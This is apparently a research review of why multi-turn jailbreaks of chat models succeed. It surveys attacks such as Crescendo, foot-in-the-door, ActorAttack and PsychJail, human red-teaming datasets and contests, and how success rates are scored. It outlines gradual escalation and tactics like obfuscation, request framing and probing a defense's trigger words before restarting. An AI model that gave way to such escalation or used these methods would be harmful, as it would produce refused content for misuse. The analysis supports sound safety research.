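# Conversation history or content: why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed

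## How a chat model reads a conversation, and what could make a multi-turn jailbreak work

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. The simplest jailbreaks use a single message. A multi-turn jailbreak uses two or more, usually starting with harmless messages and making the prohibited request later. This often works on models that refuse the same request sent alone, and researchers have automated it in many ways. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct methods in a literature search that ended in August 2026.

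It is less clear why these attacks work. One explanation is that the attacker watches the replies, adjusts, and moves from one small concession to the next. Another is that the text accumulated by the final request makes the attack work, and would have the same effect if someone pasted it in all at once. The two explanations suggest different defenses. Telling them apart takes care, partly because of how a chat model handles a conversation.

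### One text, continued

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, or word fragments, even in chat. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how the software joins a list of messages, each labeled with a role (user, assistant, or system for standing instructions), into one token sequence. It usually adds special tokens that show where a message begins or ends and who wrote it. The model then continues from the end of the sequence. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are conventions set in training, and they vary between models. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong set.

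By default, only that text carries over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call Claude from their own software, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the programmer sends the whole conversation every time. Claude needn't have written the assistant messages in it, so the programmer can fabricate a history. OpenAI's *conversation state* likewise describes each text-generation request as independent. Both companies can also keep the conversation on their servers, but this mostly saves the programmer some work. When a programmer chains a new request to an old one, OpenAI still counts every earlier token in the chain as input.

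A chat model's reply depends on the current message, x, and the history, H, which consists of all earlier user messages and model replies. The reply is drawn from a probability distribution π(x | H), where π is the target model, meaning the chat model under attack. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same x and H can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. After each turn, H grows to include the message and the reply.

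*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, uses much the same notation and adds a term for whatever else the system feeds in, such as retrieved documents or stored memories. H is what reaches the model, which may differ from what the user sees on screen. For example, a system may cut or summarize a conversation that exceeds the model's input limit, and some OpenAI models can use their own hidden reasoning from earlier turns.

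The formula has no separate term for the dialogue itself. If an hour of real exchange and a script in which somebody typed both sides produce the same H and the same x, the distribution of replies is identical. In that sense everything is content, and the dispute seems settled before anybody has run an experiment.

The question isn't settled, because H also has an order, a length, labels, and long passages in the model's own style, and any of these might shift π. H also depends on the model's replies. An attacker who sees the first reply before composing the second message can reach histories that an attacker who writes every message in advance would probably never find. So a claim that the dialogue caused the jailbreak might be about features of the finished text or about the process that produced it, and we may learn nothing about one from an experiment on the other.

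### Gradual escalation and how researchers score it

A library's chat assistant might have a rule against giving away the endings of detective novels. It would refuse a reader who asked outright who the murderer is. But a reader could instead ask about inheritance in the book, then which characters need money, then which of them were in the house that night, and finally ask the assistant to draw the conclusion. Each request is small, and by the end the assistant's own replies contain most of the solution, so the last request goes only a little beyond them.

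Automated attacks put a second language model in the patient reader's place. Four families recur in the research:

- Crescendo, by Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, opens with a general and harmless question and moves toward the goal in small steps that build on what the target model has just written.
- Foot-in-the-door, by Zixuan Weng and colleagues, borrows its name from the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request more readily agree to a larger one, and raises its requests by degrees.
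- ActorAttack, by Qibing Ren and colleagues (ActorBreaker in its later version), picks people or things connected with the prohibited subject and plans a line of questions about them.
- X-Teaming, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, divides the planning, writing, checking and revising among several language-model agents.

Crescendo depends most visibly on the conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), notes that the method relies on text generated during the conversation, so models that keep little or no history resist it better. This fits both views, because a model without the history has neither the dialogue nor the accumulated text.

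The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the result. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Against GPT-4o, foot-in-the-door had an ASR of 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three automated judges all had to agree. Crescendo's ASR fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, so the same two attacks ranked in the opposite order under the stricter rule.

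Multi-turn attacks also give the judge more replies to score. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues formally define an attack as successful as soon as any turn within the limit reaches the judge's threshold. A ten-turn attack therefore has ten chances to succeed, while a single-message attack has one. Each extra turn is also another chance for the judge to misclassify a harmless reply as harmful. These extra chances could partly explain a gap in ASR between multi-turn and single-turn attacks.

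### Seven possible causes

Many things change at once as a conversation grows. The patient reader's success might come from one or more of the seven below.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The user's text | The final request after the attacker's earlier messages, against the same request after harmless messages of equal number and length, with neutral replies in both |
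| The model's own earlier replies | The same user messages with the real replies, against the same messages with neutral replies of equal length |
| Role labels | The same words in the same order under different labels |
| Order | The same turns in a different sequence, with the final request still last |
| Length | The same final request after more or less harmless filler |
| The attacker's adaptation to replies | One attacker that sees each reply before writing on, against the same attacker writing every message beforehand, with equal budgets |
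| The number of attempts | The same attack with a small and a large allowance of messages and restarts |

Evidence from harmless chats suggests that the model's own earlier replies deserve attention, even though the attacker didn't write them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had models respond in real conversations with either the full history or reduced versions of it. Replacing every earlier assistant message with a placeholder lowered the quality of the answers only modestly, partly because 36.4% of the user messages needed no history. In some conversations, the full history made the answers worse. One user asked for code using a certain data-analysis method and then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code and introduced a bug, which didn't appear when the earlier reply was left out.

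Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, came closer to the comparison in the table. They took conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with a bare acknowledgment, and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the score rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shortening the history doesn't seem to explain the rise, because in a subset of 264 conversations, a short placeholder raised the score by 0.069 and one padded to the length of the original reply raised it by 0.068.

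The effect was also uneven. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, blanking one particular reply improved the outcome in 63.7%, but most of the positions Li and colleagues tried made no difference. These results come from tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarization, where a model's earlier text can get in the way of a correct answer. Whether earlier text also weakens refusal is a separate question, and there's no reason to expect an effect of the same size. The experimental design would still suit that question, and the results suggest looking for one or two replies that matter instead of treating all replies alike.

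The effect of role labels is harder to isolate. The obvious way to test whether an attack depends on dialogue or content is to flatten the conversation, putting the content of several turns into one user message, and see whether the attack still works. Flattening keeps the words the same, but it removes the boundaries between turns and also labels the model's replies as user text. If the flattened attack fails, either change could be responsible.

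*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studies activity inside the model under four versions of the context: the full conversation, a flattened version, the current message with no history, and the harmful goal stated plainly after a run of harmless filler turns. Comparing the full conversation with the current message alone shows what the history adds. Comparing the full conversation with the filler version is harder to interpret because the final request changes along with the history, from the attacker's own last message to the plain goal. Comparing the filler version with the plain goal alone, which the study also included, is a better way to measure the effect of length.

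Changing only the labels in a conversation may have less effect than expected. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) placed identical text under different labels and found that models identify the speaker more from a passage's style than from its label. An assistant reply moved into a user message keeps the assistant's style, so a model may still treat it as the assistant's.

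Reordering has a similar difficulty. In the library, the question about who was in the house makes little sense before the characters have come up. If a shuffled conversation fails, the cause might be the loss of gradual escalation or the loss of coherence. The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the old replies. Moving them along with their questions makes the assistant refer to things nobody has mentioned yet, while letting the model answer the shuffled questions again changes the content as well as the order.

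An attacker adapts while the conversation is under way, so editing a finished transcript can't isolate the effect of adaptation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks that write each message in light of the conversation so far, such as Crescendo and X-Teaming, from attacks that plan their messages beforehand, such as foot-in-the-door and ActorBreaker. The distinction isn't absolute, because the planned attacks can also revise a message after a refusal. When the researchers replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with those of the other attacks, the attack success rate fell substantially. They suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may do well because both make better use of the target's replies. But the components also differ in their instructions and strategies, which could explain some of the drop. A firmer test would use the same message writer with and without access to the target's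 replies.

The remaining cause is the number of attempts, which may have a large effect. Because replies are random draws, repeating a request makes success more likely even if the attacker has no skill. A request that gets through one time in twenty will get through at least once in twenty independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The figure is lower when one in twenty is the average across a whole test set, because real requests vary and a model may refuse some of them every time. Still, an attack that restarts whenever it fails owes some of its success to the extra attempts.

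Zhang and colleagues measured how much these attacks depend on search. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with only ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's ASR fell from 64.8% to 30.8% and X-Teaming's from 87.9% to 71.7%, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. Search evidently accounts for a good part of ActorBreaker's success and little of Crescendo's, at least in this range. Ten exchanges are still nine more than a single-message attack gets, so a fair comparison would also give the single-message attacker ten tries.

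### Finding an attack and replaying it

An attacker who doesn't yet know what will work has to try things and look at the results. Once a conversation has succeeded, anyone can send its messages again, so interaction may be necessary only for finding the attack. For example, the patient reader in the library may have learned only from the third reply that the assistant talks freely about alibis, but a friend who copies the reader's last two questions doesn't need to discover this.

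*Beyond Single-Turn* makes a similar distinction for evaluations in general. In what Li and colleagues call a static evaluation, the transcript is fixed beforehand, whereas in an interactive one the next input depends on the model's reply. Most experiments that edit a history are static, or nearly static, and can't measure what the attacker gained from seeing the replies.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) measured how much of a multi-turn attack is needed to reproduce its result. The researchers took successful conversations from X-Teaming and from TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They removed the earliest attacker messages and sent the rest word for word in a new conversation, where the target wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final attacker messages that recovers the original attack score, within a small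 tolerance. On average it was about half the original number of messages, and for 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming it was 51%.

This is good evidence that a replay can work with much of the conversation removed. It doesn't show that the attacker could have skipped those turns in the first place, and Wei and colleagues point out that the removed messages may have been necessary for discovering the later ones. Removing half the messages also doesn't necessarily remove half the content, because an attacker who has seen the earlier replies may use the last message or two to restate what those turns established.

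A replay can paste in the target's old replies or let the target answer afresh, as Wei and colleagues did, and results from one method don't automatically transfer to the other. Pasting in the old replies tests one particular H. Letting the target answer afresh tests the attacker's messages, and each run yields a somewhat different H. Conversations usually get into replay studies because they succeeded, and some of them succeeded by luck, so even a complete and unaltered set of messages will tend to do worse than the original when sent again with fresh replies. The proper baseline for a shortened or rearranged replay is therefore a full replay of the same messages, scored by the same judge.

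### Accumulation and organization

In *SoK*, Li and colleagues describe two competing explanations for what the history itself contributes. The accumulation hypothesis holds that a longer history weakens refusal however it is organized. The organization hypothesis holds that the arrangement of turns matters even when their amount is fixed. Ordinary attack results can't distinguish between the two, because attacks with more carefully arranged turns also tend to be longer. An experimenter can test them by keeping the amount of text constant and disturbing its arrangement. The accumulation hypothesis predicts that ASR will stay roughly the same, while the organization hypothesis predicts that it will fall.

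Both claims could be partly right, because a long history might weaken refusal somewhat in any arrangement and more in an effective one. They are claims about H, so they don't cover the attacker's adaptation or the number of attempts, which influence the histories an attacker arrives at.

"Organization" is also a broad term. In *SoK* it covers both what goes into the earlier turns and the order they come in. Suppose a history of relevant questions worked as well scrambled as it did in its original order. An experimenter who had varied only the order would count this as evidence for accumulation. But the same amount of harmless small talk might have had no effect, which would mean that the history worked because of its subject matter, not its length or order.

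## Conversations written by human red-teamers

People were persuading chat models to misbehave before researchers automated the attacks, and several groups have published these conversations. The attackers mostly chose their own methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conversation from the attacker's skill.

### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack four defenses that automated single-message attacks had mostly failed to break. The attackers were experienced red-teamers working for Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially. The vast majority had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience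 in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

The red-teamers worked in a chat window with no access to the model's internals. They couldn't edit its earlier replies or write the start of a new one, but they could talk for as many turns as they wanted and choose among three settings for how random the replies were.

The goals were 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each red-teamer had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first red-teamer achieved only partial success, a second started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked every attempt that its author rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked that result. GPT-4o, as the final judge, accepted between 88% and 94% of the jailbreaks the reviewers had approved, depending on the defense.

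All four defenses were modified versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity to disrupt harmful answers, LAT uses adversarial training on that activity, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Li and colleagues compared the red-teamers with six automated single-turn attacks.

| Defense | ASR of red-teamers | Best single automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
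|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used different standing instructions, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result. They summarize the human ASR as above 70%, which is true of three defenses but not of RR.

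Lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. The judge scored every reply in a conversation, which gave human attacks more chances to count as successes, but it scored only conversations that the red-teamer and a reviewer had both already called successful. An automated attack needed the approval of GPT-4o and one person. The study is good evidence that skilled people with a chat window and half an hour could beat these defenses, and that the automated tests had made the defenses look much stronger than they were.

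The red-teamers also did well against RMU, a method meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. On 43 questions, their ASR was 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks achieved combined. The rules were looser in this part of the study. Red-teamers chose their own questions and had no individual time limit, and the work ended after 240 hours in total.

None of these defenses included a guard model, a separate classifier that screens messages or replies for harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with guard models on both its inputs and outputs. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten dangerous questions in a set, and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the system to answer all ten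 with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This result is consistent with the earlier study, because the red-teamers there could devise a new attack for every request, and participants in the later test did extract some harmful information. The guarded system was a prototype that refused many harmless requests.

### What else differed between the people and the programs

The people in the 2024 study had several turns, while the automated attacks had one. But the people also had professional experience, up to half an hour per attempt, a choice of randomness settings, and the ability to read a reply and think about it. Any of these could have produced much of the gap. It would have helped to also test people limited to one message and automated attacks allowed several. Li and colleagues mention the first test as an idea for future work. Crescendo was an obvious candidate for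 the second, but they left it out because its code wasn't available at the time.

They also report that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn. This figure doesn't show whether longer conversations succeed more often, because it leaves out the failures. For example, 1,000 conversations might include 700 successes, of which 644 (92%) had several turns and 56 had one. If 930 of the 1,000 conversations had several turns, those would have succeeded 69% of the time and the single-turn ones 80%. If only 850 had several turns, the rates would be 76% and 37%.

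Even a full count wouldn't settle the question, because the red-teamers decided when to stop. A red-teamer whose first message works has no reason to send a second, so one-message successes will tend to come from easier requests.

The successful transcript may also omit much of the work behind it. In an optional survey by Li and colleagues, red-teamers described going back to an earlier point in a conversation, or starting over, when a defense shut it down. One of them used early questions to learn which words triggered RR, then started again without those words. The attacker used that knowledge in the final conversation, but the earlier one was not part of the target model's input. So some of the apparent advantage of dialogue came from the attacker learning about the target, which can happen just as well across separate conversations.

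Some comments suggest that history can also hinder the attacker. After a single gibberish reply from RR, the rest of the conversation was unusable, and several people found it very hard to get LAT to comply once it had refused. With DERTA and CYGNET, it was easier to recover from a failed attempt. These are impressions from a handful of people, but they fit poorly with a simple accumulation hypothesis.

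### The released conversations and their tactics

The public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. Li and colleagues released only successful jailbreaks, and not all of them, since their ASRs imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone. On legal advice, they removed sensitive material, including many conversations on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and they deleted every model reply.

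MHJ therefore can't be used to measure how often any kind of conversation works. It also leaves out the target's replies, so researchers who reuse the conversations have to let a target write new replies or do without them. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025), which flattened the conversations, counts 496 of them instead of 537. The missing 41 may be jailbreaks that had only one message to begin with, since about 8% of the HarmBench successes did.

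Each conversation comes with the time it took, the randomness setting, the red-teamer's comments and a label for its main tactic. There are seven labels:

- Direct Request: asking for the harmful content outright.
- Echoing: asking the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement.
- Hidden Intention Streamline: a series of turns that each seem harmless but add up to a harmful request.
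- Injection: supplying a specific input to obtain a particular result.
- Obfuscation: burying the harmful part in harmless material.
- Output Format: asking for a particular style or format.
- Request Framing: placing the request in, for example, a fictional or urgent setting.

Hidden Intention Streamline, which escalates gradually, is the only tactic whose definition requires several turns. The other six could in principle fit in one message. Two of those six, Obfuscation and Direct Request, were among the tactics that worked against all four defenses, as was Hidden Intention Streamline. So a jailbreak can take several turns without relying on gradual escalation. Some of the earlier turns may only have helped the red-teamer find the right wording. We can't determine from the labels how often this happened, because red-teamers picked a single label even when they had combined tactics, and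 they based it on what they thought was important.

### Collections that include failures

Other groups have kept fuller records of people's attempts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models behave badly. Visitors to DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in August 2023, attacked eight models in a public contest, and the organizers published totals in their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a machine-learning security conference. Teams first built defenses to protect a secret in a model's standing instructions, then tried to extract one another's secrets.

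| Collection | Attackers | Size | Model replies included | Failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | At least 6 per defense | 537 conversations | No | No |
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 324 people | 38,961 conversations | Yes | Yes |
| DEF CON 31 | 2,244 people | 17,469 conversations, 6,384 of them submitted for grading | Yes | Perhaps only those submitted |
| SaTML contest | 65 teams | 137,063 conversations | Yes | Yes |

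The crowdworker data are the closest to a record of ordinary people attempting jailbreaks. Workers aimed for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. After each message they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. They rated about 35% of their own attempts successful, but other people often disagreed with those ratings. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement on a yes-or-no judgment of success was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

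Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, so their data support comparisons between models, but they didn't assign the number of turns. About 50 workers also wrote some 80% of the attacks, so any pattern by length could easily reflect the habits of a few people. In two example transcripts, the models helped at first and became reluctant as the conversation grew more harmful, the opposite of a successful multi-turn jailbreak. Two examples don't establish a trend, but a dataset of only successful attacks would have left out many such conversations.

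The DEF CON success rate depends heavily on which failures are counted. Judges accepted 2,702 submissions. That is 15.5% of all conversations, the rate given in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), but about 42% of the conversations that people thought good enough to submit. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, analyzed a public copy with 6,399 conversations. That is close to the number of submissions, so the copy probably lacks most of the conversations that people gave up on. Many of the contest's 21 challenges also had little to do with refusal. In one, for example, participants had to make a model get its arithmetic wrong.

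DEF CON repeated the exercise in August 2024 with a different format. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people tested a single model, OLMo, in a contest that paid them for finding flaws the model's documentation should have disclosed. Participants set their own goals, which makes success rates even harder to compare.

The SaTML contest has the most useful data on the number of turns. About 4% of its conversations extracted a secret. Calculated from the published counts, the success rate was about 3% for conversations with one attacker message, 5% with two, 9% with three, 11% with four to seven, and 6% for longer ones. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that multi-turn conversation matters for successful attacks.

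Conversation history may well matter, but these rates don't show how much. Attackers can abandon a conversation when the first message gets nowhere, which counts as a one-message failure, and continue when the reply is encouraging. Conversations that were already going well would then run longer, even if the history had no effect on the model. Attackers could also run automated experiments, and only 30% of the opening messages were distinct, so many of the one-message failures may be near-copies of one another. Finally, a secret can leak in pieces, so extra turns can help directly in a way they wouldn't if the goal were a single prohibited answer.

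Two of the three winning teams reported starting with harmless questions. One of them, Hestia, observed that questions on unrelated subjects, such as a country's capital, made the model more likely to cooperate later. If that is right, earlier turns can help without being relevant to the goal, as the accumulation hypothesis would predict. But Hestia observed this during a contest, and a proper test would send the same final request many times with and without the unrelated questions.

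Newer contests are larger but less informative about dialogue. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) to break their rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. Participants could attack over several turns. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) presents a benchmark built from the contest, but it contains only 4,700 attacks, all of them successful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They attacked by hiding an instruction in material that the agent would read. Each attempt was a single interaction, so even the full logs would be of little use for studying conversation.

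### Jailbreak attempts in everyday use

Contests attract people who want to break models. Creo and colleagues studied a wider range of conversations by combining data from both DEF CON events with four other public sets of chats, 2.2 million conversations in all. To test whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than ordinary use, they measured vocabulary, readability, compressibility and other features in a sample of about 104,000 conversations.

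The differences were very small. The researchers measured them with Cliff's delta, the probability that a value drawn from one group is higher than a value from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to have higher values. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three were larger than 0.15 in either direction, and the largest, for length in words, was 0.20. If there were no ties, a message from one group would be longer than a message from the other about 60% of the time.

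The organizers of the first DEF CON contest had a similar impression. Their summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), describes the most successful strategies as hard to distinguish from normal prompting. Asking for a story or a role-play was often enough.

We can't learn much about multi-turn jailbreaks from the large study, however, because of how it defines a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if an automated classifier rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the model's side was toxic too. A user who swears at the model could count as an attacker. The patient reader in the library, who is polite throughout, would fall in the comparison group of ordinary users, as would most people who escalate gradually. The measures also mostly describe one message at a time,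 so they wouldn't detect a clever sequence of plain messages.

The data suggest that attackers don't need elaborate language, as both explanations of multi-turn jailbreaks would lead us to expect. The researchers also propose that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become, but the data support this only weakly, because the classifier may have missed the most sophisticated conversations.

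### An experiment that would separate people from turns

The missing experiment would give the same red-teamers the same goals and the same amount of time, and randomly assign whether they may hold a conversation. Each person would work under both conditions but never attempt the same goal twice, because what they learned the first time would help them the second.

In the one-message condition, it would be better to let people send many messages, each in a new conversation, than to allow only one message in 30 minutes. A single message would remove their chance to learn from replies and try again, as well as the history. With many separate conversations, they could read every reply and improve the next attempt, while the target would always start with an empty history. If both conditions had the same cap on total messages, any remaining difference would come from the history's effect on the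 model. A third group could write a whole conversation in advance without seeing any replies, to measure how much adaptation adds.

The researchers would need to keep every message and reply, including refusals, restarts and abandoned conversations. The judge shouldn't know which condition a reply came from. The researchers should also resend each successful final request to the target several times with its history unchanged, because the same prompt may not work every time. In a contest described in the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, more than 80 experts tried to extract protected data from AI applications, and identical prompts sometimes produced a leak and sometimes didn't.

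This experiment wouldn't take unusually long. With 240 goals, two conditions and 30 minutes per attempt, the attacks would take at most 240 hours, the same as the biology part of the MHJ study. If about half the attempts succeeded and the results were independent, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 percentage points. It would need to be larger if success depended heavily on who was attacking. But the red-teamers beat the combined automated attacks by 43 points on RR and 65 on LAT, so if conversation accounts for even a third of that gap, the experiment would probably detect it.

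## Comparing complete single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Automated attacks avoid one difficulty with the human studies, because the same program can attack with one message or with many. But a longer attack usually also gets more tries, adds more text and gives the judge more replies to score. Researchers often attribute the difference in ASR to conversation, though the extra tries alone can produce a very large gap.

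### AutoAdv and the arithmetic of repeated tries

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the widest gaps. The attacker, a language model called Grok-3-mini, disguises a harmful request and sends it to the target, and a judge scores the reply. If the attack failed, the attacker uses the reply to write a follow-up in the same conversation. This repeats until an attack succeeds or the turns run out. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five.

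Reddy and colleagues attribute the five-turn attack's higher score to gradual steering, and suggest that long exchanges weaken the target's defenses. But the five-turn attack starts with the one-turn attack and then gets up to four more attempts, so it could have scored lower only by luck.

Suppose the library's assistant reveals the murderer in 20% of its replies, regardless of what came before. A reader who asks five times will learn the answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The success rate more than triples even though the earlier turns have no effect. The same calculation with AutoAdv's 35% gives 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, which is slightly more than the attack achieved.

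AutoAdv's conversations may still have contributed something, because repeated tries help less when some requests are harder than others. If half the requests succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 20%, but five tries raise it only to 46%. Requests in real test sets do vary in difficulty. In *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single-turn attack called Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15.1% of requests with one try and 93.5% with 50. If all the requests had been equally hard, 20 tries would have reached 96%. Five fresh tries with AutoAdv's opening message would probably also have succeeded on less than 88% of requests, and conversation may account for the difference.

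Turns in one conversation aren't independent tries, either. Let pₜ be the share of requests that succeed on turn t, out of those that failed on every earlier turn. The ASR after five turns is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

The library calculation sets every p to 20%. In a real conversation, p can rise because the target has already supplied part of the answer or because the attacker has learned something from the replies. It can also fall because a refusal in the history may make another refusal more likely. The easiest requests succeed first and the remaining ones are harder, so p tends to fall even if the history has no effect on the target.

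The size of the gap also depends on how effective the first message is. *AutoAdv* (2025), a November paper on the same attack, reports an ASR of up to 95% on Llama 3.1 8B within six turns, but a gain of at most 24% over single-turn attacks. Whether that gain is in percentage points or relative, the single-turn ASR on this model must have been at least 71%, about twice the earlier figure, which left much less for later turns to add.

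### The turn on which PsychJail succeeds

A multi-turn attack may not need its later turns. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over five turns, and recorded when each attack first succeeded. They tested 543 requests on each of four small open models. The last column below is p₂, calculated from the published rates.

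| Target | Success by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | Turn-2 success among requests that failed on turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 43.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 75.5% |

The median successful attack worked on the first turn for all four targets. Feng and colleagues point out that most later turns therefore continue a jailbreak that has already happened. Anyone who looked for the cause in the full transcripts would be crediting messages sent after the attack had succeeded.

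The training encouraged early success by dividing the reward for a harmful reply by the turn number, so a success on turn five earned a fifth as much as one on turn one. By the end of training, the first success came one to three turns earlier. Crescendo is designed to delay its harmful request, so there's no reason to expect the same pattern from it.

PsychJail's overall lead over the best single-turn attack in the same study was about 24 percentage points. Its first message alone did roughly as well as that attack, and the later turns added about 21 points on average. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from having further turns, which could reflect either more tries or a real effect of dialogue.

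On Mistral, the second turn had a higher success rate than the first, which suggests more than repetition. Fresh tries of the same kind should do no better on the second turn, because the requests that remain are harder. Either the history helped or the attacker wrote a better second message, perhaps because it had read the reply or because it had learned to use a stronger technique second. On the other three models the rate fell, which fits repeated tries but doesn't rule out some benefit from the conversation.

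### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

The networking company Cisco ran a much broader comparison in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 across all models). For eight of the models, the single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often on some of these models, and single-turn prompts on others.

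| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |

Merely adding turns to the single-turn attacks could hardly have produced a negative gap of 35 points in ASR. The two test sets must also differ in some other way, such as their goals, their tricks or how skillfully they were written. For example, Amazon's Nova models may be unusually vulnerable to particular tricks in the single-turn set. Any such difference could also explain part of the positive gaps.

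Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal", but it supports their practical conclusion that a buyer can't infer a model's multi-turn ASR from its single-turn ASR. Cisco goes further in a summary that also covers an earlier study of open models, where multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates. It calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". That is true if it means that every tested model fails some multi-turn attacks, but it would be wrong to conclude that adding turns always makes a model more vulnerable.

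Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR from 88% to 43% in an otherwise identical test, a larger effect than the number of turns appeared to have for most of the models. Conley and Chang also divided the attacks into five strategies. Gradual escalation had the lowest overall ASR, at 20%, and role-play had the highest, at 30%. Role-play fits easily into a single message, so this ordering gives little support to the idea that multi-turn attacks work mainly because they escalate. The difference is modest, though, and within each strategy ASR varied by about 80 to 90 percentage points across models.

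### Selected attacks and equal numbers of attempts

Some large gains come from selecting effective attacks. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Language models wrote the candidates, and the researchers tested them on several target models. They kept the attacks that succeeded often, had a model rewrite borderline cases and discarded the rest.

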